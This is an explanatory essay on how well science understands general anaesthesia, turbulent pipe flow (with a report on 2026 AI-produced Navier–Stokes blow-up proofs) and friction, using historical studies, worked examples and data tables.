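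A patient can also be awake without moving, because anaesthetists often give a muscle relaxant. In a national audit in Britain and Ireland, published in 2014, about 1 patient in 19,000 reported being aware during a general anaesthetic. The rate was about 1 in 8,000 among patients given a relaxant and 1 in 136,000 among those not given one.

No instrument measures consciousness directly, but some monitors estimate it from the brain's electrical activity. The BAG-RECALL trial (2011) compared one of these monitors with an alarm that sounded when the level of anaesthetic in the patient's breath fell too low. Among roughly 5,700 high-risk patients interviewed afterwards, seven in the brain-monitor group had definitely been aware during surgery, compared with two in the breath-alarm group. The trial gave no evidence that the brain monitor works better, and it found too few cases of awareness to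 show that the breath alarm does.

### How the lipid explanation failed

Nerve cell membranes are largely lipids, or fats, and Meyer and Overton's results suggested that anaesthetics work by dissolving in them. In one later version, the *critical volume hypothesis*, the dissolved molecules make the membrane swell until its proteins stop working properly. If so, high pressure should reverse the swelling, and tadpoles anaesthetised with alcohol do start swimming again at pressures above 100 atmospheres.

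However, the changes researchers measured in membranes at surgical doses were very small. Warming a membrane by about one degree has a similar effect, yet a mild fever does not make people unconscious.

The rule also has exceptions. Alcohols with longer carbon chains dissolve better in oil and are stronger anaesthetics, but their strength increases only up to a certain chain length. In tadpoles, the alcohol with 12 carbon atoms is potent and the one with 14 has no effect, although it is at least as soluble in oil. *The Molecular Mechanisms of Anesthetic Action* describes other exceptions that Koblin and Eger found among compounds rich in fluorine and similar elements. Some of these, called *non-immobilisers*, dissolve well enough in oil to be anaesthetics but do not immobilise animals.

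Some anaesthetics also come in two forms that are mirror images of each other. Both forms dissolve equally well in simple oils, so the lipid explanation predicts that they should be equally potent. But one form of etomidate, an injected anaesthetic, is more than ten times as potent as the other. The difference is smaller for isoflurane, and *Inhaled Anesthetics*, a recent review, notes that it is less marked in living animals than in laboratory preparations.

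In 1984, Nicholas Franks and William Lieb in London showed that the rule does not require a lipid site. They tested a wide range of anaesthetics on luciferase, the enzyme that makes fireflies glow, which they had purified so that no membrane was present. The anaesthetics still dimmed the light, at close to the concentrations that anaesthetise animals, by competing with the enzyme's normal fuel for a greasy pocket. Such a pocket tends to bind the same molecules that dissolve well in olive oil, but its limited size could explain why very long molecules fail to anaesthetise.

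Luciferase plays no part in human anaesthesia, so the experiment could not identify the real target. It did show that a protein site would also produce a close match between potency and oil solubility. The rule thus lost its explanation but predicted the strength of ordinary anaesthetics as well as before.

Lipids may still have a role. In 2020 a group at the Scripps Research Institute reported that inhaled anaesthetics break up ordered patches of lipid in cell membranes, releasing an enzyme that opens a potassium channel and reduces the cell's activity. Fruit flies without the enzyme could still be anaesthetised, but less easily.

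### Many targets and no agreed common step

Researchers now have good evidence of the protein targets of some anaesthetics. In 2003 a Swiss group bred mice with one amino acid changed in a receptor for the inhibitory transmitter GABA. Propofol and etomidate no longer prevented these mice from reacting to a painful pinch, and the animals recovered from the drugs sooner. Inhaled anaesthetics lost much less of their effect. Ketamine and xenon have little effect on GABA receptors but block the NMDA receptor, through which nerve cells excite each other.

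Dissimilar molecules can therefore cause unconsciousness by acting on different proteins, which makes the original puzzle less strange. But this does not show which of a drug's many targets matter, a question that *Therapeutic Values of General Anesthetics*, another recent review, treats as unsettled. It also does not explain why blocking one receptor and strengthening another both cause unconsciousness.

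Many researchers now look for a common effect on brain circuits. *Common functional mechanisms underlying dynamic brain network changes across five general anesthetics*, a brain-imaging experiment in rats, treats the drugs' shared mechanism as still unclear and lists several candidates. Anaesthetics may stop distant parts of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, from exchanging information. They may disconnect the cortex from the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, or close a "gate" in certain large cortical cells that combine signals from both regions. They may also act on the regions that control sleep and waking. *Neural Circuit Mechanisms of General Anaesthesia Induction* reports that losing and regaining consciousness seem to be separate processes, so a complete theory may need a different explanation for each.

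A change in brain recordings that accompanies unconsciousness may be its result rather than its cause, as with the blood markers in studies of ECT. For example, Adam Eisen and colleagues (2024) found that activity in the cortex of monkeys took longer to settle after a disturbance such as a sound when the animals were under propofol than when they were awake. The study did not show that this instability causes unconsciousness, and it tested only one drug.

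A minority of researchers still argue that anaesthetics share a single target. *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported* argues that the Meyer–Overton rule would be an odd coincidence if inhaled anaesthetics worked through many proteins, and proposes that the target is microtubules, the tiny tubes that give cells their shape. In a 2024 experiment, rats given a drug that stabilises microtubules took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under isoflurane. This is weak support, because nerve cells also use microtubules to transport materials, and the delay does not show that quantum effects are involved. The luciferase experiment also makes the coincidence less odd, since any protein with a greasy pocket of the right size could follow the rule.

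Even a complete list of the targets that anaesthetics act on might not explain how the drugs cause unconsciousness. Researchers would also need a theory of how the brain produces consciousness, and they have several competing ones.

### The fall in deaths

Hannah Greener, a healthy 15-year-old in the north of England, died in January 1848 within minutes of inhaling chloroform to have a toenail removed. Her doctor had nothing to monitor her with except perhaps a finger on her pulse, according to the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 1999).

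The first large count of deaths from anaesthesia came a century later. Beecher and Todd (1954), in *A study of the deaths associated with anesthesia and surgery*, reviewed the records of 599,548 patients who had anaesthesia at ten American university hospitals between 1948 and 1952. They judged the cause of each of the 7,977 deaths among these patients. They attributed one death in every 1,560 patients to anaesthesia, including deaths in which it was only an important contributing cause. Patients who received a muscle relaxant died from anaesthesia at about six times the rate of other patients. Beecher and Todd suspected that the relaxants were toxic. Later anaesthetists mostly blamed the failure to support patients' breathing until the relaxant had worn off.

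The best long-term comparison is *Perioperative and anaesthetic-related mortality in developed and developing countries* (Bainbridge, Martin and colleagues, 2012), which pooled 87 studies covering more than 21.4 million general anaesthetics.

| Deaths per million anaesthetics | Before the 1970s | 1970s–80s | 1990s–2000s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anaesthesia the only cause | 357 | 52 | 34 |
| Anaesthesia a contributing cause | 650 | 323 | 143 |
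| Any cause | 10,603 | 4,533 | 1,176 |

Deaths caused only by anaesthesia fell from about 1 in 2,800 to 1 in 29,000, even though later patients were sicker before surgery. Beecher and Todd's figure, equivalent to 641 per million, belongs with the second row. People sometimes compare it with a modern figure from the first row, which exaggerates the improvement.

These numbers are less exact than they look. Doctors often disagree about whether anaesthesia caused a death, and most of the studies counted deaths only during surgery and in the following day or two. Counting over a longer period can show a different trend. *Mortality and cardiac arrest rates of emergency surgery*, a later meta-analysis, found that deaths around the time of emergency operations had fallen since 2000 but deaths within 30 days had not.

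More recent studies mostly report fewer than 1 anaesthesia-related death per 10,000 anaesthetics, according to *Perioperative and Anesthesia-Related Mortality*. That paper, an eight-year survey of one teaching hospital, found no such deaths. Even if a hospital gives 30,000 anaesthetics without a death, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1 in 10,000.

### Training, drugs and machines

Over the same decades, specialist training became longer and more common. Anaesthetists gave up ether and cyclopropane, which could catch fire or explode, and later replaced halothane, which occasionally destroyed the liver. Manufacturers gave the cylinder connection for each gas its own pattern of pins, so that nobody could attach nitrous oxide where oxygen should go, and built machines that would not deliver a mixture with too little oxygen. In the 1970s, Jeffrey Cooper, an engineer in Boston, and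 his colleagues collected accounts of 359 preventable incidents and attributed 82 per cent to human error, such as failing to notice a disconnected breathing tube. This made equipment that prevents or reveals errors look worthwhile.

Nobody can say how much each change contributed. Bainbridge and colleagues list training, drugs, patient selection, monitoring, infection control and intensive care as possible causes, but the studies they pooled did not record enough detail to test any of them. None of these changes required a theory of how anaesthetics remove consciousness.

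### The Harvard monitoring standards

Many people credit the improvement to monitoring rules. In the early 1980s, anaesthetists made up 3 per cent of the doctors at Harvard's nine teaching hospitals but accounted for more than 12 per cent of malpractice insurance payments, according to Eichhorn's *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety* (2020). Some anaesthetists still left the room during operations. Eichhorn chaired a committee that wrote minimum standards, which Harvard adopted in March 1985 and published in 1986 as *Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School*. Among other things, the standards required staff to measure blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, according to APSF's *Is There Minimal Essential Monitoring??*.

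The American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted similar standards in October 1986. They required a qualified person to stay in the room throughout and an alarm to sound if the ventilator became disconnected. The society "encouraged" pulse oximetry, which measures oxygen in the blood by shining light through the skin from a clip on the finger, but did not require it until a revision in 1989.

Eichhorn reviewed serious accidents among about a million relatively healthy patients anaesthetised at the Harvard hospitals between 1976 and 1988. According to Islam and Auerbach's *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety*, he found 11 accidents due solely to anaesthesia, 10 among about 757,000 anaesthetics given before monitoring standards were introduced and one among about 244,000 given after. The difference was not statistically significant. At the earlier rate, the later group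 would have had about three accidents, and one or none would occur by chance roughly one time in six.

Eichhorn, who helped write both sets of standards, considers the insurance record better evidence. Harvard's anaesthetists paid 66 per cent less for malpractice cover in 1991 than in 1986, and he argues that insurers would not have cut prices unless accidents had become rarer. His argument is reasonable, but premiums also depend on court awards and competition, and they would have fallen whatever had made anaesthesia safer.

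Reviews of malpractice claims support the same conclusion. In *Role of monitoring devices in prevention of anesthetic mishaps* (1989), expert reviewers judged that pulse oximetry combined with capnometry, which measures carbon dioxide in the breath, would have been the most useful way to prevent accidents. But knowing how a case ended influences experts' judgments. *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies* (Cooper, 1992) describes an experiment in which researchers gave 112 reviewers case histories with the outcome altered. The reviewers were much more likely to call the same care inappropriate when they believed the injury was permanent.

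The timing also limits how much the standards can explain. Most of the fall in deaths caused only by anaesthesia came between the first and second periods in the pooled data, and the second period ended only a few years after the standards appeared. The standards could have had more effect on deaths to which anaesthesia contributed, which fell in richer countries from 234 per million in the 1970s–80s to 85 in the 1990s–2000s.

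### The oximetry trial

Researchers in a Danish trial randomly assigned 20,802 surgical patients to monitoring with or without a pulse oximeter, from their arrival in the operating theatre until they left the recovery room. *Pulse oximetry for perioperative monitoring* (Pedersen, Nicholson and colleagues, 2014) reviews this trial alongside four smaller ones.

| | Oximeter | No oximeter |
|---|---|---|
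| Low blood oxygen detected | 7.9% | 0.4% |
| One or more complications after surgery | 10% | 9.4% |
| Deaths in hospital | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Deaths possibly due to anaesthesia | 3 | 4 |

Staff with an oximeter noticed far more episodes of low oxygen and gave more oxygen in response. They also recorded fewer cases in which the heart muscle was short of blood, 12 compared with 26. But their patients had just as many complications and deaths. Even so, 18 per cent of the anaesthetists said an oximeter had helped them avoid a serious event, and 80 per cent felt more secure with one.

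The trial is good evidence that oximetry does not greatly reduce ordinary complications in a well-run hospital. It was large enough that it would probably have detected a fall from 9.5 to 8 per cent. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that correcting moderately low oxygen a little sooner probably makes no difference to how patients fare. A monitor can work as designed and still bring no benefit if most of its warnings concern problems that would have done no lasting harm.

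The trial shows almost nothing about deaths from anaesthesia. There were three such deaths in one group and four in the other, which is compatible with oximetry preventing four-fifths of them or tripling them. Cooper reports the lead investigator's estimate that a trial would need about a million patients to detect a 25 per cent reduction. Trained staff also watched the patients without oximeters, so the trial tested only what oximetry adds to observation by staff. A larger trial is unlikely, because many anaesthetists now refuse to work without an oximeter.

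The result may not apply in poorer countries, where staff and equipment are scarcer. In the 1990s and 2000s, anaesthesia alone caused 141 deaths per million anaesthetics in less developed countries and 25 per million in more developed ones, and Bainbridge and colleagues found a decline over time only in the more developed countries. The gap may be partly because patients in poorer countries more often need surgery for injuries or advanced disease. The incomplete theory of anaesthesia cannot explain the gap, because doctors in rich and poor countries work with the same theory.

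## Turbulent flow in pipes and around structures

In *laminar* flow, a fluid moves in smooth layers that slide past each other. In *turbulent* flow, it breaks up into irregular eddies of many sizes. Honey running off a spoon is laminar, while the water in a city main and the wind around a building are almost always turbulent. Eddies mix fast and slow fluid, which greatly increases friction. Turbulence therefore affects how big a pump a pipeline needs, how much fuel an airliner burns and how hard a storm pushes on a chimney.

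Claude-Louis Navier and George Gabriel Stokes worked out the basic equations of fluid motion in the first half of the nineteenth century. Physicists do not seriously doubt these equations for ordinary liquids and gases, but no one has found a way to derive from them most of the quantities that engineers need.

### The Reynolds number

In 1883 Osborne Reynolds, an engineer in Manchester, ran water through a glass tube and released a thin thread of dye at the entrance. At low speeds the thread stayed straight along the whole tube. When he let the water run faster, the thread began to waver some way down the tube and then suddenly mixed with all the water around it. The change depended on a combination of four quantities, now called the *Reynolds number*:

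Re = ρVD/μ

Here ρ is the fluid's density, V is its average speed, D is the pipe's diameter and μ is the fluid's viscosity, or resistance to sliding over itself. The units cancel, so Re is a pure number. Viscosity evens out any disturbance when Re is small, but disturbances can grow when it is large.

Flow in a pipe is normally laminar below a Reynolds number of about 2,300 and turbulent above about 4,000. In between, it may switch between the two. These limits are only typical, because the transition also depends on how disturbed the fluid already is. Reynolds kept the flow laminar up to about 13,000 by letting the water stand until it was very still, and later experimenters reached about 100,000. Real pipes have pumps, bends and vibrations, so engineers assume turbulence at Reynolds numbers that high and try not to design for the range between 2,300 and 4,000.

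### Why the equations do not give the averages

For a fluid of constant density, the main Navier–Stokes equation is

ρ(∂u/∂t + u·∇u) = −∇p + μ∇²u + F

This is Newton's second law for a small parcel of fluid with velocity u. The left side is mass times acceleration, per unit volume. The right side is the sum of the forces from pressure p, viscosity, and other sources such as gravity (F). A second equation, ∇·u = 0, requires as much fluid to enter any small region as leaves it. The difficult term is u·∇u, which multiplies the velocity by its rate of change from place to place. It arises because the fluid carries its own motion along with it.

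An engineer choosing a pump needs to know the average flow, not where every eddy goes. In 1895 Reynolds proposed splitting the velocity into an average and a fluctuation, then averaging the equations. This works for every term except the one that multiplies velocities together, because the average of a product can differ from the product of the averages. Suppose the speed at some point alternates between 1 and 3 metres per second. The average speed is 2, and its square is 4, but the squares of the two speeds are 1 and 9, which average 5. The extra 1 can't be calculated from the average speed alone, since a steady flow at 2 metres per second has the same average speed, but its squared speed averages 4.

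In the averaged equations, this extra piece acts like additional friction inside the fluid, and engineers call it the *turbulent stress*. Its most important part in a pipe is −ρ⟨u′v′⟩, where u′ is the fluctuation along the pipe, v′ is the fluctuation towards or away from the wall, and the brackets stand for an average. An eddy moving towards the wall brings fast fluid from the middle of the pipe, and one moving away from the wall brings slow fluid. Both exchanges slow the flow in the middle, as if the fluid were far more viscous.

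In three dimensions, the engineer has four equations but ten unknowns: three components of average velocity, the average pressure and six turbulent stresses.

One can derive six more equations, one for each stress. But this means multiplying the original equation by a velocity, which turns products of two fluctuations into products of three. There are ten of these, as well as new terms involving pressure. Equations for those ten contain fifteen products of four fluctuations, and so on without end. This is the *closure problem*. To stop the sequence, someone has to add a relation that does not follow from the equations, and usually has to measure its constants.

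### From 64/Re to Moody's chart

To find the pressure lost to friction along a pipe, engineers use the Darcy–Weisbach formula:

Δp = f × (L/D) × (ρV²/2)

Here Δp is the pressure lost over a length L, and f is the *friction factor*, a pure number. The formula defines f, so it is useful only if f can be found by other means.

For laminar flow, the basic equations are enough. Consider a cylinder of fluid of radius r in the middle of the pipe. The pressure difference pushes it forward with a force of Δp × πr², and friction on its side, which has an area of 2πrL, holds it back. In steady flow the two forces balance, so the friction per unit of area is Δp × r/(2L). In laminar flow this friction is also equal to the viscosity multiplied by how quickly the speed changes with distance from the centre. The fluid touching the wall does not move, so one can start there and add up the changes in speed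 towards the centre. The average speed comes out as

V = Δp × D²/(32μL)

Putting this into the Darcy–Weisbach formula gives f = 64μ/(ρVD), or 64/Re. The number 64 comes from geometry and Newton's law, and experiments agree with it.

In turbulent flow, the forces on the cylinder still balance, but the friction on its side now includes the turbulent stress. Nobody can calculate that stress from the average speed, so the derivation can't be completed.

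In the early 1930s Johann Nikuradse, who worked with Ludwig Prandtl in Göttingen, measured friction in pipes by gluing sand grains of a uniform size to the inside and recording the pressure loss at Reynolds numbers up to about a million. The grains made no difference to laminar flow. In turbulent flow, friction rose with the size of the grains relative to the pipe. At high enough speeds the friction factor stopped changing with the Reynolds number and depended only on the roughness.

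Commercial pipes have bumps of many sizes, and their friction changes more gradually than it did in Nikuradse's pipes. Cyril Colebrook, who had studied this with Cedric White in London, published a formula in 1939 that joins the results for smooth and rough pipes:

1/√f = −2 log₁₀[e/(3.7D) + 2.51/(Re√f)]

Here e is the pipe's roughness, given as the size of sand grain that would cause the same friction at high speed, not as the height of the bumps. Finding e for a new material therefore also requires a flow test. The logarithm has some theoretical support, because Prandtl and Theodore von Kármán had argued that the average speed should rise with the logarithm of the distance from the wall. The constants come from fitting the formula to measurements.

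Because f appears on both sides, engineers have to solve the formula by repeated guesses. In 1944 Lewis Moody, a professor at Princeton, plotted the formula as a chart so that they could read f directly, and textbooks still print his chart. Frank White's textbook *Fluid Mechanics* says the chart is accurate to within about 15 per cent.

### Choosing a pump

Suppose a factory wants to send water at 2 metres per second through 100 metres of level steel pipe with an inside diameter of 100 millimetres. Water at room temperature has a density of about 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre and a viscosity of about 0.001 pascal-seconds, so

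Re = 1,000 × 2 × 0.1 ÷ 0.001 = 200,000

The flow is therefore turbulent. New steel has a roughness of about 0.045 millimetres, which makes e/D equal to 0.00045. Starting with a guess of 0.02 for f on the right side of Colebrook's formula gives 0.0185, and putting that value back in gives 0.0186, after which the answer hardly changes. The pressure loss is then

Δp = 0.0186 × (100/0.1) × (1,000 × 2²/2) ≈ 37,000 pascals

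or 37 kilopascals (kPa), about a third of atmospheric pressure. The laminar formula would give a friction factor of 0.00032 and a loss of only 0.64 kPa, which is nearly 60 times too small.

The pipe carries 15.7 litres a second. Multiplying this flow by the pressure loss gives the power needed to move the water, and a typical pump might turn 70 per cent of its motor's output into useful work. The table compares the calculated result with the result if the true friction were 15 per cent higher.

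| | As calculated | 15% more friction |
|---|---|---|
| Friction factor | 0.0186 | 0.0214 |
| Pressure loss | 37 kPa | 43 kPa |
| Power needed by the water | 0.58 kW | 0.67 kW |
| Power needed from the motor | 0.83 kW | 0.96 kW |

Manufacturers sell motors in standard sizes, including 0.75, 1.1 and 1.5 kilowatts, so the engineer would buy the 1.1-kilowatt motor with or without the error. If the pump could supply only 37 kPa, the water would flow about 7 per cent more slowly. A pressure gauge and a flow meter would reveal the shortfall on the first day.

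An exact theory of turbulent friction would not make the estimate much more reliable, because the engineer is also uncertain about the pipe's roughness and diameter. If rust raises the roughness to 0.15 millimetres, the pressure loss goes up by 23 per cent. For a given flow of water, the loss is roughly inversely proportional to the fifth power of the diameter, so a pipe that is 97 millimetres wide instead of 100 loses about 16 per cent more pressure.

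### Faster flows and unusual fluids

Colebrook's formula is empirical, so it too may be unreliable outside the range in which it was tested. In the 1990s, Mark Zagarola and Alexander Smits at Princeton used highly compressed air to measure friction in a very smooth pipe at Reynolds numbers up to 35 million, about ten times as high as Nikuradse had reached with smooth pipes. Friction at the top of this range was only a few per cent higher than the old smooth-pipe formula predicted, so extending the formula that far would have caused only a small error, though engineers had no evidence of this beforehand.

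The formula is much less accurate when the fluid changes in a way it does not include. In the 1940s the chemist B. A. Toms found that dissolving a little of a long-chain polymer in a liquid can sharply reduce turbulent friction. In water, a few tens of parts per million of a suitable polymer can cut friction by more than half. Because the density and viscosity hardly change, the Reynolds number stays almost the same, and Colebrook's formula predicts almost the same friction as for pure water. Operators of the Trans-Alaska oil pipeline have used such additives since 1979 to move more oil with the same pumps.

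### Turbulence models with fitted constants

Moody's chart applies only to pipes. For flow through a valve or over a wing, engineers usually divide the space into small cells and have a computer solve the averaged equations in each. To close the equations, they estimate the turbulent stress with a set of rules called a *turbulence model*.

Most such models use an idea that Joseph Boussinesq proposed in 1877, that eddies act like extra viscosity. The best-known is the *k–epsilon model*, which Brian Launder and Brian Spalding at Imperial College London presented in its standard form in 1974. It calculates this extra viscosity (divided by the fluid's density) as

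νₜ = 0.09 × k²/ε

Here k is the energy of the fluctuations per kilogram of fluid, and ε is the rate at which viscosity turns that energy into heat. The model has an equation for how each changes from place to place, and the two equations contain four more constants, usually 1.44, 1.92, 1.0 and 1.3. Researchers chose the five values to match simple experiments. For example, they based 1.92 on how quickly turbulence dies away behind a grid in a wind tunnel.

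Engineers trust the model for flow in ducts, ventilated rooms and other places where the fluid mostly follows the walls. It is less reliable when the flow breaks away from a curved surface, as it does over a stalled wing, because it often predicts that the air will stay attached too long. It can also fail on a flow that seems similar to those it predicts well. With the standard constants, it predicts fairly accurately how fast a jet from a long narrow slot spreads, but overestimates the rate for a jet from a round hole by about a third. An engineer can change a constant to correct the prediction for the round jet, but this makes the prediction for the slot jet worse.

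Aircraft designers tend to use other models, such as one that Philippe Spalart and Steven Allmaras published in 1992 for flow over wings. It also has fitted constants and predicts some flows poorly. Choosing a model therefore depends on knowing which flows other people have checked it against.

### Direct and learned simulation

In *direct numerical simulation*, a computer solves the original equations without a turbulence model, following every eddy. The grid cells must be small enough to capture the smallest eddies, in which viscosity turns the motion into heat. Andrey Kolmogorov argued in 1941 that the ratio in size between the largest and smallest eddies grows as Re^(3/4), so in three dimensions the number of cells grows as Re^(9/4). The computer must also take shorter time steps, which makes the total work grow roughly as Re³. A tenfold increase in the Reynolds number therefore requires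 about a thousand times as much computation.

Sergio Pirozzoli and colleagues (2021) simulated a short section of smooth pipe at Reynolds numbers up to about 285,000, higher than in the factory example. Their friction factors differed from Prandtl's formula for smooth pipes by about 2 per cent. A large enough computer can therefore calculate the right friction from the Navier–Stokes equations. But each simulation, like an experiment, gives the answer for one pipe at one Reynolds number rather than a general formula. A rusty steel surface would also be much harder to simulate.

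Direct simulation of whole vehicles is still far from practical. Spalart estimated in 2000 that simulating an airliner or a car this way would need about 10¹⁶ cells and would not be practical until around 2080. Engineers sometimes compromise with *large-eddy simulation*, which computes the large eddies directly and models the small ones. Researchers mostly use direct simulation to study simple flows in detail and to test models that need less computation.

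Some researchers now use the results of detailed simulations to train neural networks. Julia Ling and colleagues (2016), then at Sandia National Laboratories, trained a network on such simulations to predict the turbulent stress from the average flow. They designed it so that rotating the coordinates could not change its answer, as the physics requires. It improved on standard models in two flows that were not in its training data, in a square duct and over a wavy wall. Dmitrii Kochkov and colleagues (2021) at Google trained a network to correct the errors of a simulation whose grid cells are too large. They reported results as accurate as those from cells 8 to 10 times smaller in each direction, computed 40 to 80 times as fast. However, their turbulent flows were two-dimensional, which makes them much simpler than flow in a pipe.

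Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim (2024) examined 76 papers reporting that a learned method beat a standard numerical method on fluid-related equations, and found that 60 had used a weak baseline for comparison. For example, a learned method may look fast because the researchers ran the conventional one with unnecessarily small cells. Learned models can still be useful to someone who needs many similar calculations and can check a sample of them, but they are a poor choice for a flow unlike those in the training data. The k–epsilon model has the same limitation, although engineers have had 50 years to learn where it fails.

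### Wind-tunnel models

The equations are also useful to people who cannot solve them. For air moving much slower than sound, if one measures lengths as multiples of an object's size and speeds as multiples of the wind speed, the fluid's density and viscosity appear only in the Reynolds number. Two objects of the same shape, in the same kind of wind and at the same Reynolds number, must therefore have the same pattern of flow. This lets an engineer measure the force on a small model and calculate the force on the full-size structure without a theory of turbulence.

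Matching the Reynolds number is often hard. A car model at one-tenth scale would need air at 300 metres per second to represent a car travelling at 30. That is close to the speed of sound, where air compresses and the comparison fails. Some laboratories pressurise or chill the air to raise the Reynolds number without raising the speed.

The mismatch matters less for a building with sharp corners, because the air breaks away at the corners over a wide range of Reynolds numbers. On a rounded structure, the point where the air breaks away can move. The drag coefficient measures wind force, adjusted for size and speed. For a smooth cylinder, it falls from about 1.2 to 0.3 near a Reynolds number of 300,000, so a test below that value would greatly overestimate the coefficient above it. Engineers often roughen small models of round structures so that the air breaks away where it would at full size.

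### The collapse at Ferrybridge

On 1 November 1965, three of the eight cooling towers at Ferrybridge C, a power station under construction in Yorkshire, collapsed in a gale. Each was a concrete shell about 114 metres high. Nobody died, but the other five towers were damaged. The towers stood in two rows, and all three that fell were in the downwind row.

The designers had estimated the wind load from wind-tunnel tests on a single tower. At Ferrybridge, the front row disturbed the wind and channelled it through the gaps, so the towers behind had to withstand stronger and more irregular loads. The official inquiry also criticised the designers for using the wind's average speed over a minute, when a gust lasting a few seconds was long enough to load a tower fully. Wind pressure rises with the square of the speed, so a gust 20 per cent faster than the average pushes 44 per cent harder.

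The safety margin was also smaller than it looked. Wind pulls upwards on the side of the tower facing it, while the tower's weight presses down, and the steel bars in the concrete have to resist only the difference. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the weight presses down with 100 units and the designers expect the wind to pull up with 110, which leaves 10 for the steel. If the wind load is 20 per cent higher than expected, the upward pull is 132 and the steel has to resist 32, more than three times as much. That would break the tower even if the steel were twice as strong as the calculation required, though its designer might believe it could survive twice the expected wind load.

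The single-tower tests may have been accurate for a single tower, but the designers mistakenly applied them to a group. A complete theory of turbulence might have let the designers calculate the extra load, but they did not need one to see that the tests were unsuitable. Wind-tunnel scaling requires the model's surroundings to match the real ones, and a test with all eight towers would have met that condition. The owners rebuilt the fallen towers to a stronger design and strengthened the others. Later designers of cooling towers allowed for gusts and the effect of neighbouring towers.

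### The 2026 claim about the Navier–Stokes equations

The best-known mathematical question about the equations is whether an incompressible fluid in three dimensions that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed within a finite time. Reaching infinite speed in this way is called a *singularity*, or blow-up. A real fluid cannot move infinitely fast, so a singularity would mean that the equations had stopped describing it. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered a million dollars for a solution to each.

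On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that a singularity can form. An internal AI system produced the proof, and the group that found the solution had about 10,000 AI agents working at once. In the proof, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid at rest and creates a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches. The vortex shrinks as it speeds up, so its energy stays finite while its speed grows without limit. OpenAI also released a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

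The result is probably correct, but the formal review is unfinished. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, the Clay institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that it would not hurry its review. The institute's rules allow the outside force. They also require a solution to have been published for at least two years and to be generally accepted before the institute considers it for the prize. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

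In October, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge reported that the Lean code does not match the paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen still thinks the code contains a valid solution, and OpenAI accepts that its models may have found two different proofs. According to UA.News' early December article *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, which relays a BBC report, humans have verified OpenAI's solution less firmly than a recent AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers.

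Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, made a second claim in a 79-page paper posted on 20 November, arguing that a fluid can blow up without any outside force. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* calls this a stronger result than OpenAI's. However, a key step depends on a file of numerical data that had not appeared by late November, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, so outsiders could not fully check it.

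Neither proof would give engineers a friction factor, even if mathematicians accepted it. Each shows that one specially constructed flow reaches infinite speed. A friction factor is an average over many eddies in an ordinary flow, where the speed stays finite. The fluid in the prize problem also fills all of space, or a box that repeats in every direction, so there is no pipe wall to cause friction. Engineers would still need the turbulent stress to calculate friction at a wall, and the closure problem would be just as difficult.

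A proof of the opposite result would not have helped either. Mathematicians proved long ago that smooth flows in two dimensions stay smooth, but nobody has derived the averages of two-dimensional turbulence from the equations. Cook writes in *Navier-Stokes in the news* that the prize problem concerns theoretical properties of little practical interest, and that people have solved the equations numerically for decades. Freiberger (2026) likewise says in *Has AI cracked a $1m maths problem?* that the result does not affect the uses of the equations in aircraft design or weather forecasting.

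In the 1990s, Charles Doering and Peter Constantin used the Navier–Stokes equations to prove an upper limit on the drag in a fluid between two sliding plates, without settling whether the flow stays smooth. The limit holds for turbulent flow and needs no fitted constants. Later mathematicians have lowered it, but it is still far above the measured drag, so it can't replace a measured friction factor.

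The new work could still help indirectly. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Buckmaster said that deeper insight into the equations would probably provide new tools for understanding complicated flows, which could lead to better models of turbulence and of lift on aircraft. That depends on people understanding the proofs. The Clay institute's page *Navier-Stokes Equation* justifies asking for a proof because it gives "not only certitude, but also understanding". OpenAI's 166-page manuscript has so far provided more certitude than understanding. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University who believes it is correct, told NPR that it "doesn't teach us much" in its present form and needs serious rewriting.

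## Friction and wear

Friction resists the sliding of one solid surface over another, and wear is the loss of material that sliding causes. They affect how quickly a car stops, how much power a gearbox wastes and how long an artificial hip lasts. Engineers predict both with rules even simpler than Colebrook's formula for pipes, but each rule contains a constant that someone has to measure.

### The classical rules

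Leonardo da Vinci wrote down two rules of friction in his notebooks in the 1490s but never published them. The French physicist Guillaume Amontons found them again in 1699. Friction is proportional to the load pressing the surfaces together, and it does not depend on the area over which they appear to touch. Charles-Augustin de Coulomb confirmed both rules in 1785 after more thorough experiments, and added that friction changes little with speed once sliding has begun. In modern notation,

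F = μN

where F is the friction, N is the load and μ is the *coefficient of friction*. Leonardo thought μ was a quarter for all smooth surfaces, and Amontons put it at about a third. In fact it ranges from less than 0.1 for Teflon on steel to about 1 for rubber on a dry road.

A brick is no harder to slide on its largest face than on its end, even though the largest face appears to touch about three times as much of the table. Amontons and Coulomb thought friction came from interlocking bumps that one surface had to climb to slide over the other. But sliding down a bump returns the energy used to climb it, so interlocking does not explain why sliding uses up energy. The obvious alternative was that surfaces stick together, but then friction ought to increase with area.

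### Contact at tiny bumps

Philip Bowden and David Tabor, working mainly in Cambridge from the late 1930s, showed how surfaces could stick together and still obey the rule. Even polished metal is hilly under a microscope, so two surfaces touch only at their highest bumps, or *asperities*. The pressure there is so great that the metal flattens until the contact area is large enough to carry the load. Hardness, H, is the pressure at which metal gives way like this, so

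true area = N/H

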